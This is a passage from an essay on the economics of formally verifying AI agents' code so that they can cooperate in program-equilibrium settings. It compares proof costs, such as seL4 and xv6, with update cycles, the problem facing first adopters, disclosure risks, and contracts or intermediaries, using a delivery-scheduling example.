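Suppose a delivery company's scheduling program meets one competitor at one loading dock each morning, and half of its competitors are verified. A program with seL4's costs would take about 960 years to break even, and the cheaper one would take nearly ten years. If the company used the same program at 1,000 docks, it would break even in 350 days with seL4's costs, or in four days with the cheaper program.

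To reduce F a hundredfold, verifying an agent would have to take about 12 person-weeks. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's verification of the xv6 kernel with AI agents took roughly a fortieth of the person-years that seL4 took, not counting the cost of running the AI agents. A module that only decides whether to cooperate could be much smaller than a kernel.

Updates can undo these savings. If every update requires a new proof, the agent has to earn back F before the next one. Suppose the company updates its program every 30 days and half its competitors are verified. At 1,000 docks it gains $270,000 between updates, enough to pay for a $31,500 proof but not a $3.15 million one. At a single dock it gains $270, less than an engineer's pay for a day. Repairing the old proof, or keeping the verified module separate from the code that changes often, would usually cost less.

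Two agents that meet only once have to recover the whole cost of the proof from that meeting. This could make sense for a deal worth many millions of dollars, but hardly for everyday transactions between agents that change every week.

The method is better suited to a few standard programs that many companies use unchanged. If 1,000 companies shared the cost of a $3.15 million program, each would pay $3,150 and break even after 350 meetings if q were 50%. Every company that joined would also raise q for the others. Halpern and Pass point out that an equilibrium is easier to maintain when the recommended program is free to download and any alternative costs money to write. This would discourage elaborate alternatives, but not DefectBot, which anyone can write in one line.

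### The first adopters

A company that verifies its agent before anyone else has a q of zero. It pays F, plus c at every meeting, and gains nothing. With the figures above, it loses money on every meeting until more than 5% of the agents it meets are verified. If every company waits for the others to go first, none will verify its agent, even though all might gain by verifying together.

Agents can lower this barrier by announcing whether they have a proof to offer. A company then pays for a check only when the other agent announces a proof, and its average gain per meeting becomes q(g − c), which is positive for any q above zero. A false announcement costs the other side $1 and gains the liar nothing, because the check fails. But recovering F can still take a long time. When 1% of agents are verified, the average gain is 19 cents per meeting, so the company needs about 16.6 million meetings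 to recover $3.15 million, or 166,000 to recover $31,500.

Companies that already meet often could adopt a program together, so that q is high among them from the start. An agent's owner could also make checking cheaper for others. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) suggest making the agent easier to understand, or even paying part of the other side's costs. They doubt that such payments could make checking free, because the checker would be tempted to do a careless job and keep some of the money.

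Some companies will stay out because publishing their code is itself costly. A scheduling program might reveal to competitors which customers a company favors, and the company cannot undo that disclosure. It should add the expected loss to F.

Disclosure can prevent cooperation that would otherwise happen. In an example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business together, and one of them then protects the profits with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, they will steal the money. The password's owner expects this and refuses to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation were impractical. The code that FairBot reads must therefore not contain passwords.

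### The price of a contract or an intermediary

A company can often use an ordinary contract or an intermediary instead of a proof, so it should choose a proof only if the proof is cheaper or does something they cannot. Suppose the companies that might verify their agents would also accept an intermediary that charges a fee per meeting. If every agent is verified, a proof costs c + F/N per meeting. Over 350,000 meetings, that is $10 for the $3.15 million program and $1.09 for the $31,500 one. An intermediary that charges less is the better choice if both sides trust it. A loading dock that already handles every truck could probably label the trucks itself for very little.

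A contract's cost depends more on the number of partners than on the number of meetings. If lawyers charge a company $5,000 to draw up each agreement, contracts with ten competitors cost $50,000, far less than a program as expensive as seL4. Such a program becomes cheaper than contracts only when there are more than 630 competitors. A program that cost $31,500 would be cheaper from the seventh competitor on. These figures leave out the cost of checks and lawsuits. A standard contract would also lower the legal bill, just as a standard program would lower the engineering bill.

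A contract can also leave some questions open. If it says that a truck is urgent when "a reasonable customer would need the goods that day", a court can decide later what that means. A proof needs an exact definition in advance, which adds to F. But a court can act only after someone notices the false label and finds out who was responsible, and only against an offender within its reach. Two companies in countries that do not enforce each other's judgments may therefore have reason to pay for a proof even when a contract would cost less to write.
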